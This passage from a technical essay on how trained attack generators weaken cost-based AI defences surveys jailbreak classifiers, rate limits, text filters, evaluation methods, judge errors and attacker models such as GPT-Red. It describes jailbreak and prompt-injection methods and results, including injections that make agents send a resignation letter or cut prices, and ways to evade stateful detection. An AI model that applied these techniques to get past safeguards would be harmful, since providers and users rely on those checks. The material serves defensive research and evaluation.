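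The counts are also small. If the final system were as easy to break as the two separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. The chance of finding one or none would then be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 12\%$$

The same calculation with the two-stage system's rate gives 48%, so the test provides almost no evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage one. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series, which makes comparisons with the earlier systems less certain.

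The two-stage system's history is the best reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but expert testers outside the programme found some with automated tools and substantial effort. The final system passed the same kind of test with about a third as many queries. This is fair evidence that it resists people who work mostly by hand, but weak evidence for attackers who automate.

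Other companies' safeguards have taken less time to break. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

A generator could remove most of the human hours an attack takes, although this is an inference, since the main tests in both papers used people or fixed collections of attacks. The loss of quality in disguised answers is harder to remove. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who wants correct instructions faces that loss however quickly a generator writes the prompts. The gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, as the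 team warns.

The provider can also repair the classifier. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Such repairs work best against people who copy an attack exactly. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely circulated prompts, so they built new versions from the same ideas.

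Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that partly accounts for reuse. It has separate scores for how much effort a known technique takes to apply and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Public techniques get the maximum score for availability, so a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find would be rated more severe once it was published.

Anthropic doesn't treat its present safeguards as sufficient for every future model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

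### Rate limits, bans and detection of repeated queries

A search attack on a hosted image classifier usually sends a long run of nearly identical images, since each one tests a small change to the last. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed catching attackers by this pattern. A stateful defence keeps a store $Q$ of past queries and uses a function $H$ to reduce each image to a short description. It flags a new image $x$ if

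$$\max_{x' \in Q} \; \text{similarity}\big(H(x), H(x')\big) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The service can then reject the query or ban the account. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), these defences differ mainly in their choice of $H$. The dependence on search is documented, because the 2019 proposal rests explicitly on the hypothesis that attack queries resemble one another more than ordinary ones do.

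The 2019 paper itself exposed a weakness in the idea by introducing a general strategy for hiding the similarity between queries. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the original detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, partly because it cleared its memory after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts could keep going. Blacklight's faster method of comparing queries cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

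*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attackers have since bypassed Blacklight too, and that harmless images resembling each other, such as stills from a security camera, can set off false alarms. Raising $\tau$ would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Another kind of defence flags accounts that send many images close to the boundary between two labels, but an attacker who has reached that boundary is probably close to succeeding.

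An attacker who trains a generator on a surrogate can avoid this kind of detection by sending a single adversarial image that resembles no earlier query. This follows from how the defence works, though none of these papers tests it. An attacker who trains against the live service, or copies the model by querying it, still leaves a record of queries. Researchers have proposed stateful defences against copying too.

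For language models, the more tries an attack still needs per success after training, the more a ban costs the attacker. Suppose a provider closes an account after five tries. An attack that needs 26 tries per success, as *SALSA* did on Llama-2-13b-chat, uses up about five accounts for each success. An attack that needs two tries gets two or three successes from every account. The protection then depends on the price of an account and whether the provider can link accounts belonging to one person.

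Providers also review traffic after the fact. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempted and successful jailbreaks, and OpenAI suspended the IHO team's account during preliminary experiments. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at AISI found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that developing an automated attack raises many flags even when single conversations look harmless, and AISI favours monitoring across conversations. If an attacker builds a generator on someone else's model, the target's provider doesn't see those flags, and they are noticed only if someone monitors the other model.

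### Filters for unnatural text

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, including the gibberish that GCG produces. It relies on attackers needing a lot of compute to find strings that are both effective and readable. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested such filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They concluded that attacks were harder to adapt to a defence for text than for images, because search methods for text were weak and took a lot of compute to run. They left open whether better search methods would change this.

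AdvPrompter removed much of that burden for some models. Hand-written templates and generators that learn to rewrite whole requests, such as Jailbreak-R1, don't depend on gibberish.

The filter still narrows the attacker's choice, since AdvPrompter's readable strings did much worse than AmpleGCG's gibberish on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It also takes little compute, so it is worth having against people who download old strings, provided it doesn't block too much legitimate text. A small model can also assign low probability to code, serial numbers and less common languages, so the filter may block them too. The evidence comes mostly from open models released in 2023, so it is a poor guide to how much a filter adds to a current commercial system.

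### Models trained only against weak or short searches

Adversarial training requires new attacks at every stage, so developers are tempted to use quick ones. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how this can fail. An image classifier trained on attacks that take a single gradient step may learn to make that step point in a direction unhelpful to the attacker. The quick attack then produces weak changes to the image, so the classifier looks robust even though stronger changes of the same size still fool it.

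In such a case the developer's test measures how well one search method works, and a generator that finds attacks in a different way can do much better. McFadden and colleagues' malware experiment comes closest to testing this directly. Detectors trained on samples from the best search did far worse against a learned policy than detectors trained on the policy's own samples. The language results are consistent with this. On CAT, IHO succeeded on about half of the test requests, while new GCG searches succeeded on none.

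This defence's dependence on costly attacks is an inference. The policy's samples may have been better training data because they were more varied, not because the attack was stronger. In either case, a developer can respond in much the same way, by training on several kinds of attack and holding back another for testing. Training against one generator isn't enough, because an attacker can train the generator further, as AdvPrompter showed.

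### Private weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients, make unlimited attempts and remove safeguards. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, that attackers can switch off any separate monitoring model, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts. Its experts broke open-weight models far faster than well-defended closed ones. Davies also reports much less progress on safeguards against attackers who can change the weights directly.

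Private weights therefore make an attack more difficult. But developers also keep weights private for commercial reasons, so it is an inference that they rely on slow search for safety. A generator removes part of this advantage because the attacker can do the demanding work on an open model, as the IHO team did with Qwen2.5-32B before attacking a hosted commercial model. The attacker still needs an account and can't disable the provider's classifiers or prevent repairs.

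The advantage is also temporary. In its trends report, AISI estimated that the best open models were then four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who wants a particular capability can wait for an open model that has it. AISI argues that the delay is still valuable because society can use it to prepare.

### Malware classifiers and detectors of synthetic media

That these detectors depend on attacks needing a lot of time or many tries is also inferred from attacks on research models. Tricker removed nearly all of the search time per picture when the attacker had a copy of the image detector, and learned policies evaded Android detectors with fewer tries than search needed. Search was already practical in both cases, so the time and tries it needed gave little protection even before these attacks. A vendor of malware detection can still rely on the attacker needing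 a program that runs, and on any monitoring of that program's behaviour. A service that screens images can keep its detector private and limit queries to it.

### Protective changes to artists' images

Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that an image model trained on them learns the wrong style. The usual roles are reversed here, because the defender runs the search and the person copying the style tries to undo it. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Glaze*. Let $x$ be the picture, $x_T$ the same picture repainted by software in a different style, and $e$ the part of an image model that turns pictures into features. Glaze looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

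$$\min_\delta \; \lVert e(x + \delta) - e(x_T) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with the visible difference kept below a limit}$$

To people the picture still looks like the artist's work, while its features resemble those of the other style.

The protection depends on removal of the change taking more skill or effort than a copyist will spend. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, using human raters to judge the resulting imitations. They found that ordinary image processing, such as upscaling with existing software, undid much of the protection from Glaze and similar tools. Removal therefore took little skill or effort, even without a trained remover.

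*LightShed* (2025), by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, amortizes the removal by training a network to recognise protective changes and subtract them from the picture. Because the protection tools are public, anyone can make training examples by running these tools on other pictures. Once trained, the network needs no new search for each picture.

Artists are worse off than most defenders because they can't update copies that others have already downloaded. A better version of Glaze would protect only what an artist publishes afterwards. The tool may still deter someone who collects pictures in bulk and doesn't bother to clean them. Its makers warn that it isn't a permanent solution, and artists who would be seriously harmed by a single successful imitation shouldn't depend on it.

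### Guarantees that don't depend on search

Some defences come with a proof that no attack of a certain kind exists, so it makes no difference how cheaply an attacker can search. The best-known method for images is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyse in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$, no change smaller than

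$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, for example, $R$ is about 0.64 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The system has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so there is a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

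The scope is very narrow. On ordinary photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of that size spread evenly over them would alter each by

$$\frac{0.5 \times 255}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.33$$

on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The universal perturbations described earlier changed values by up to 10. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who crops or repaints the picture.

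*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) offers a comparable guarantee for text. The system removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the filter blocks a harmful request with nothing added, the system also blocks that request with any ending of up to $d$ tokens, because one of the versions it checks is the original request. This covers endings from both GCG and *SALSA*, however hard they are to produce. The system needs up to $d + 1$ checks per prompt, increases the risk of false alarms, and gives no protection if the attacker rewrites the request or the filter misses the original.

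In the table, "documented" means that developers or researchers have said that the defence depends on attacks staying costly, and "inferred" means that this follows from test results or from how the defence works.

| Defence | Attacker cost it assumes | What amortization removes | What remains | Dependence and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Many expert hours per universal jailbreak | Potentially most of the hours, after the first success | Poorer answers, repairs, monitoring | Documented. Strong evidence on manual attacks, little on generators |
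| Rate limits, bans, stateful detection | Many similar queries to the target | Queries used for search, if training happens elsewhere | Tries per success, price of accounts | Documented for stateful detection. Effect of generators inferred |
| Unnatural-text filters | Slow search for readable strings | Most of the search time on weaker models | More tries on well-trained models | Documented. Good evidence on older open models |
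| Training against weak searches | Stronger attacks take too long to find | Search time for each stronger attack | Resistance to the attacks used in training | Inferred. Moderate evidence, best for malware |
| Private weights | Slow search without gradients | Search on the target, if attacks transfer | Filters, account controls, repairs | Inferred. Strong evidence that access matters, mixed on transfer |
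| Malware classifiers | Search for a working file that passes | Some of the tries per file | Files must run, behaviour monitoring | Inferred. Good on research models, thin on products |
| Synthetic-image detectors | Search for each picture | Nearly all search time, given a copy of the detector | Secrecy of the detector, limits on queries | Inferred. Strong with a copy, mixed without |
| Protective image changes | Effort to clean each picture | Skill and work per picture | Deterrence of careless copying | Inferred. Strong evidence that removal works, even without training |
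| Certified bounds | None within the stated limits | Nothing within those limits | The full guarantee, over a narrow range | No dependence on search cost. Mathematical proof |

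## Test the defence with a trained attacker

Someone with permission to test a system can train an attacker against it and record what each success costs. If the system runs on another company's model, the tester needs that company's permission too. The company may still suspend the tester's account, as the IHO team found.

### Why a low score on known attacks proves little

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed list of published attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences with attackers that adjusted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

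The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes, and a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
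| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial |

A defence's score can depend heavily on the attacker. Against Meta-SecAlign, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time, but on a harder set of tasks.

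Testing against a fixed list of attacks is misleading because developers often build the defence with those attacks, or similar ones, in mind. The defence may then block them without removing the weakness they exploit. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked on the same models with and without the prompt defences.

Readers can't use the table to rank the defences, because the team tested each one roughly as its original paper had. Attackers can also do better than the automated attacks did. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

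The study also gives little information about how hard each defence was to break. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know only whether each defence worked, so they deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing. Limbach and colleagues object that these attacks need unrealistic amounts of computing and must be adapted to each defence by hand.

Amortization partly answers that objection, because an attacker such as IHO can train once and use the result on many requests. The objection still applies when the attacker must train again for every request, or when an expert must redesign the attack for every defence.

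### Fix the threat model

The tester should write down the attacker's goal, access and knowledge before starting, because each affects the result. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the whole model, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only its answers. A customer of the bookshop is in the last group.

An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON checks for injected instructions by running the model again without the user's request and seeing whether it takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about its design, and 95% with that information. A tester should normally assume that the attacker knows the design.

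The goal has to be specific enough to score, so the bookshop could use "the chatbot names the murderer in a protected novel" but not "the chatbot misbehaves".

Several attackers are worth including, since each one estimates a different cost:

| Attacker | What its result estimates |
|---|---|
| The plain request, repeated | Success that needs no attack |
| A published generator | Cost to someone who downloads it |
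| A new search for each request | Cost without amortization |
| A generator trained on a similar model | Cost to an attacker whose training the operator can't see |
| A generator trained on the complete system | Cost to an attacker who adapts to this defence |
| Skilled people | Weaknesses that the automated attacks miss |

"Complete system" includes the filters and any other checks around the model. A generator that learns from a judge's scores can train against them all together, because it needs only the system's final answers.

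### Hold out requests and targets

Suppose the bookshop wants to protect the endings of 100 novels. It could train an attacker on 60 of them and test it on the other 40, with every genre in both groups. If it tested on the same 60, it couldn't tell whether the attacker had learned a general method or memorised what works for particular books.

Limbach and colleagues split their requests this way and also didn't use the test requests to choose settings. Doing so would have leaked information from the test into the attacker. A tester who needs to compare settings should set aside a third group of requests for that.

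Targets need the same separation if the tester wants to measure transfer. *SALSA* kept its source models out of the tests and checked that no test request was among those used to find the strings.

A random split tests the attacker only on more requests of the same kind. To test it on an unfamiliar subject, the bookshop would have to leave a whole genre out of training.

Forty test requests give a rough estimate of the success rate. For a rate near 50%, the usual margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 requests.

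### Count the whole budget

The one-time cost should include staff time and all training runs, including failed ones. The cost of each further attack should include the cost of judging the answer.

The attacker's budget should include the work of judging outputs, because someone who makes 500 tries has to find the one that worked, which can be hard. A customer who hasn't read the novel can't easily tell the real murderer from one the chatbot has invented, and a novice may be no better at recognising correct technical instructions. A tester who uses the right answers to pick out successes gives the attacker help that a real one might not have. This is a reasonable precaution, but the report should mention it.

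### Report a curve over tries

A single success rate hides the number of tries behind it, so the tester should report the rate for several numbers of tries. Suppose that the tester makes $m$ tries at a request, of which $k$ succeed. The chance that $n$ of those tries, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}$$

If 5 of 100 tries at a request succeed, the formula gives a chance of about 42% that at least one of 10 tries will succeed. Averaging this chance over all requests gives one point on the curve. Limbach and colleagues use this formula because it draws on all the tries, which makes the estimate steadier than one based on the first ten alone.

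The tester has to keep going after the first success to know $k$. The formula also assumes that the order of the tries doesn't matter. That holds for a generator that draws each candidate independently, but not for an attacker that learns from each reply. For that kind of attacker, the tester should run the whole attack several times and record when each run first succeeds.

Evaluators should report the attacker's one-time training time and query count next to the curve. The bookshop might report: "After 30 hours of training and 90,000 queries, the attacker learned 40% of new endings within 10 tries each." A reader can then work out the average time and number of queries per ending for an attacker who wants one ending or a thousand, and for one who got the generator without having to train it.

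### Errors by automated judges

Most tests use a language model as the judge, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, where guessing would have scored 50%.

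That result covers only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, because the team wanted to save human labelling effort. This removed the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so accuracy across all of a target's answers would be higher. But an attack's success rate depends on the doubtful answers that remained, and a second judge was little help in sorting them.

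Using more judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed above 50%.

Attacks that make many tries benefit most from the judge's errors. One of the five, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge passes just one. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for these errors and the lowest afterwards.

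A judge's errors also matter more when the defence is stronger. Let $h$ be the share of answers that are truly harmful, $a$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $b$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly passes. The share of its reported successes that are real, called its precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a h}{a h + b(1 - h)}$$

Suppose a judge counts 90% of harmful answers as successful attacks, but also 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a weak target's answers are harmful, 92% of the successes the judge reports are real. If only 1% of a strong target's answers are harmful, 31% of the reported successes are real. A tester therefore can't assume that precision measured on a weak target holds for a strong one.

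Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several reported successes for each request instead of stopping at the first, and correcting the success rate for the judge's precision. The tester can estimate precision by having people label a random sample for each combination of attack and target, much as the IHO team did. Because the correction assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, people should still read the answers that decide the most important cases.

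Another option is to keep only the requests that judges handle well. Selecting 41 of the original 100 raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons between attacks more reliable, but a defender shouldn't drop a dangerous request just because it is hard to score.

Human labels have limits too. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers marked whether the model was trying to comply, so they counted instructions as harmful even when the instructions wouldn't work.

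### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer and get the answer wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse questions that are harmless and easy to mark, such as school mathematics. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

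$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Only questions that the jailbroken model answers count towards the tax, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 90% right but gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The tax reached 92% for PAIR, while an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models did no better than smaller ones in tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

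That last finding seems not to hold for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biology questions. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. One reason is that 19 of the jailbreaks encoded the question, and the more capable models were better at reading the code.

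The two studies used different attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. PAIR can garble a question while rewriting it, whereas the jailbreaks in the later study were fixed templates. GCG's strings leave the question unchanged, and they barely reduced accuracy on any of the Claude models. Generators that imitate GCG, such as AmpleGCG and *SALSA*, would probably also reduce accuracy very little for the same reason.

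The tax still averaged 21.8% across the Claude models on the questions that needed the most reasoning, and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In an early test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks failed to get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some of the complicated codes that often got past them reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

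The exception, an automated attack from AISI researchers called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, matters most for a defender. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology questions past the classifiers, with a loss of less than 5% on the three protected models. One run produced 135 reusable pieces of text, so an attacker could run it once and use the results on many questions. The versions that fooled the classifier best had no greater loss than the rest.

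The evidence comes from one company's models, and multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for dangerous work. But the researchers were Anthropic employees testing their company's own safeguards, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They advise developers not to rely on attacks making a model's answers worse when writing a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to release. A tester can instead measure the loss of quality by running each successful attack on harmless questions of similar difficulty with known answers.

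### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack its Atlas browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf. The attacker proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator and receives a record of what the agent would have done. It can revise the injection several times before submitting a final version.

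In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

This attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. That access helps a developer find weaknesses before outsiders do, but it means the attacker's costs are not a direct estimate of an outsider's costs.

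In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a stronger attacker trained alongside a varied group of defending models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a failure, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting while still finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of new scenarios against the older model GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, so an operator watching only the live machine would have missed the practice. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over \$100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel a customer's order.

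In a paper also titled *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) says the one-time training run used computing on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and calls it the largest documented training run for language-model safety. Few outside attackers could pay for a run that size, although cheaper methods may find some of the same weaknesses.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is a large improvement, but it measures resistance to an attacker whose output the model had trained on. A more demanding test would be to train a new attacker against the finished model, because further training partly restored AdvPrompter's success against a model that had trained on its attacks.

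The 0.05% is also an average per attempt. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

Real attempts vary in difficulty, so the true figure could be very different, but the example shows why evaluators should plot success against the number of tries even when the rate is very low.

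GPT-Red has continued to find new problems, including prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). This happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effects outside it. If such an attack worked in practice, one success could lead to many more without further attempts by the attacker, so testing a single agent would overestimate the attacker's effort per success.

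### Deciding what to release

Publishing a trained generator gives everyone else its one-time cost for free. Other researchers can then test their defences with it, but so can an attacker. The teams in this section made different choices:

| Work | Shared | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| IHO | Code and trained attackers | Collected attack prompts and answers |
| *SALSA* | Sample code, with full code promised under restricted access | Unrestricted access to the full code |
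| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Methods and some example attacks | The full attack system |
| Zhu and colleagues | Short descriptions of the jailbreaks | Full templates |
| FAR.AI | Scores, costs and shortened transcripts | Full transcripts, except to the affected providers |
| GPT-Red | Methods, scores and examples | The trained attacker |

Limbach and colleagues withhold the prompts because using them would take no skill or computing. They argue that the trained attackers add only slightly to the risk from existing jailbreaks and make research more reliable. But anyone who can run a trained attacker can produce new prompts, so withholding the existing ones mainly stops people who lack the equipment or patience to do that.

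*SALSA*'s restriction is stricter but may achieve little. The network is small and learned from strings that are already public, so a competent programmer could probably build something similar. The public release of AmpleGCG-Plus likewise undercut the earlier plan to restrict AmpleGCG.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use the abilities it was trained to have. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that it works too well to release. Keeping it internal makes sense because GPT-Red would be so expensive to reproduce, but outsiders can't check the 0.05% figure or use GPT-Red on other companies' products.

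Nasr and colleagues argue for openness on the grounds that, without capable public tests, developers will deploy defences that only look strong. Publishing a method supports that aim but still leaves attackers to train their own generator, whereas publishing a trained generator spares them that step.

For someone who has tested their own system, the choice depends largely on whether the targets can be repaired. If the generator works only on a hosted service, the tester can give it to the provider, wait for a fix, test the fix against a retrained generator, and then publish the costs and success rates. If it also works on open models that people have already downloaded, no repair will reach every copy, and there is a strong argument for publishing the results but keeping the generator under controlled access.

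## Rebuild the margin on something other than search cost

If testing shows that a generator has made a system cheap to attack, the developer can still raise other parts of the attacker's cost. The earlier formula gives the average cost per success as $F/n + k(g + t)$. The developer has little influence over $g$, the cost of producing a candidate, but better training can raise $k$, the number of tries per success. Changing the defence can lower $n$, the number of successes that share the one-time cost $F$, and account controls can raise $t$, the cost of a try. The developer can also reduce the value of a success, which the formula leaves out.

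### Let the defender amortize too

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing because it runs a new search for every training example. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, used a generator to do that work for image classifiers. Standard training looks for the single most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image $x$ with label $y$. Their method learns a whole distribution $p$ of damaging changes:

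$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \max_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\big[ L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \big] + \lambda H(p) \Big\}$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss and $H$ is entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink to the single worst change, and the method would become standard adversarial training.

Learning a separate distribution for each image made training nearly five times slower than standard adversarial training, while using a generator that outputs the distribution for any image made it nearly twice as fast. Using the generator sacrificed little accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with it kept about 50% accuracy under a collection of attacks, compared with 48.3% for standard adversarial training and 50.6% for learning each distribution separately. But the attacks still fooled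 the classifier on about half of the images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 88%, down from 95% without adversarial training.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) saves the injections found by its searches and reuses them. The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore prompt injections on 19,157 examples. In one, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the injected text demands an anagram of "fire". For each example, an attacking model tried 240 injections on the current version of the target, about 4.6 million in total, and the target trained on the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre graphics cards. The team then used the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on 8 cards, with no new searches.

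They also changed the training objective. Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence, teaches a model to prefer the proper answer $y_w$ to the answer $y_l$ that obeys the injection, while staying close to the undefended model's behaviour on the same attacked prompt. That behaviour is the weakness the training is meant to remove. SecPO compares the model with the undefended one on the prompt before the injection, $x_{\text{clean}}$. It minimizes $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and

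$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})} \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_0$ is the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign's objective is the same except that it uses $x_{\text{inj}}$ in all four places.

The table shows attack success rates on Qwen3.6-27B. PISmith is an amortized attack, with a generator trained separately against each defended model.

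| Attack | Tries | Meta-SecAlign | With saved injections | With saved injections and new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 800 | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP search | 800 | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 10 | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, agent tasks | 800 | 78.8% | not tested | 8.8% |

The saved injections accounted for most of the improvement against the trained attacker, but the searches still succeeded about half the time until the team changed the objective. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The training assumes that the system labels untrusted text for the model, and it doesn't cover malicious users.

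On the agent tasks, the mean cost of a successful attack rose from \$5.92 with Meta-SecAlign to \$34.90 with SecPO, and the mean number of tries rose from 109 to 227. These averages leave out failed searches, and SecPO's rest on only seven successes in 80 cases. If every failed search used all 800 tries, the attacker made about 325 tries per success against Meta-SecAlign and 8,570 against SecPO. On that assumption, SecPO increased the tries needed per success about 26-fold, compared with about twofold when failed searches are left out.

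The dollar figure will probably fall. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the search that uses cheaper attacking and judging models, and a full run on all 80 cases costs less than \$200. If it broke the same seven cases, each success would cost under \$29, including the money spent on the cases it failed to break.

An amortized attacker would also pay the higher search cost only once. Someone who collected 100 successful injections to train a generator would pay about \$3,490 instead of \$592, before counting failed searches. Spread over 10,000 successes, the difference is 29 cents per success.

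The rise in $k$ may last longer, because the attacker has to make the extra tries for every success. PISmith needed at most 11 tries per success against Meta-SecAlign and about 550 against SecPO, which is the best evidence that SecPO does more than slow down search. But PISmith is a small attacker, with 4 billion parameters and 100 training examples, and a generator learns little when nearly all its attempts fail. Search found working injections for 13.3% of the same set of tasks, so there are successful attacks for a better generator to find.

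**Activation Consistency Training.** Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model's internal activity directly. They take a clean prompt and the same prompt with an attack added, and compare the activations $h$ at the last few tokens, which both prompts share. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(\text{attacked})[\ell, t] - h_0(\text{clean})[\ell, t] \big\rVert^2$$

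over layers $\ell$ and shared positions $t$, where $h_0$ comes from the original model. The shared tokens are mostly the markers just before the reply, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful GCG strings crowd out the request.

The team then trained a new attacker against each defended model, with about 19,200 attempts per attacker. Each attacker tried to make the model begin its answer with "Hacked!". The fixed attacks in the table got one try each, and each trained attacker got eight.

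| Target | Fixed attacks: undefended | Fixed attacks: defended | Trained attacker: undefended | Trained attacker: defended |
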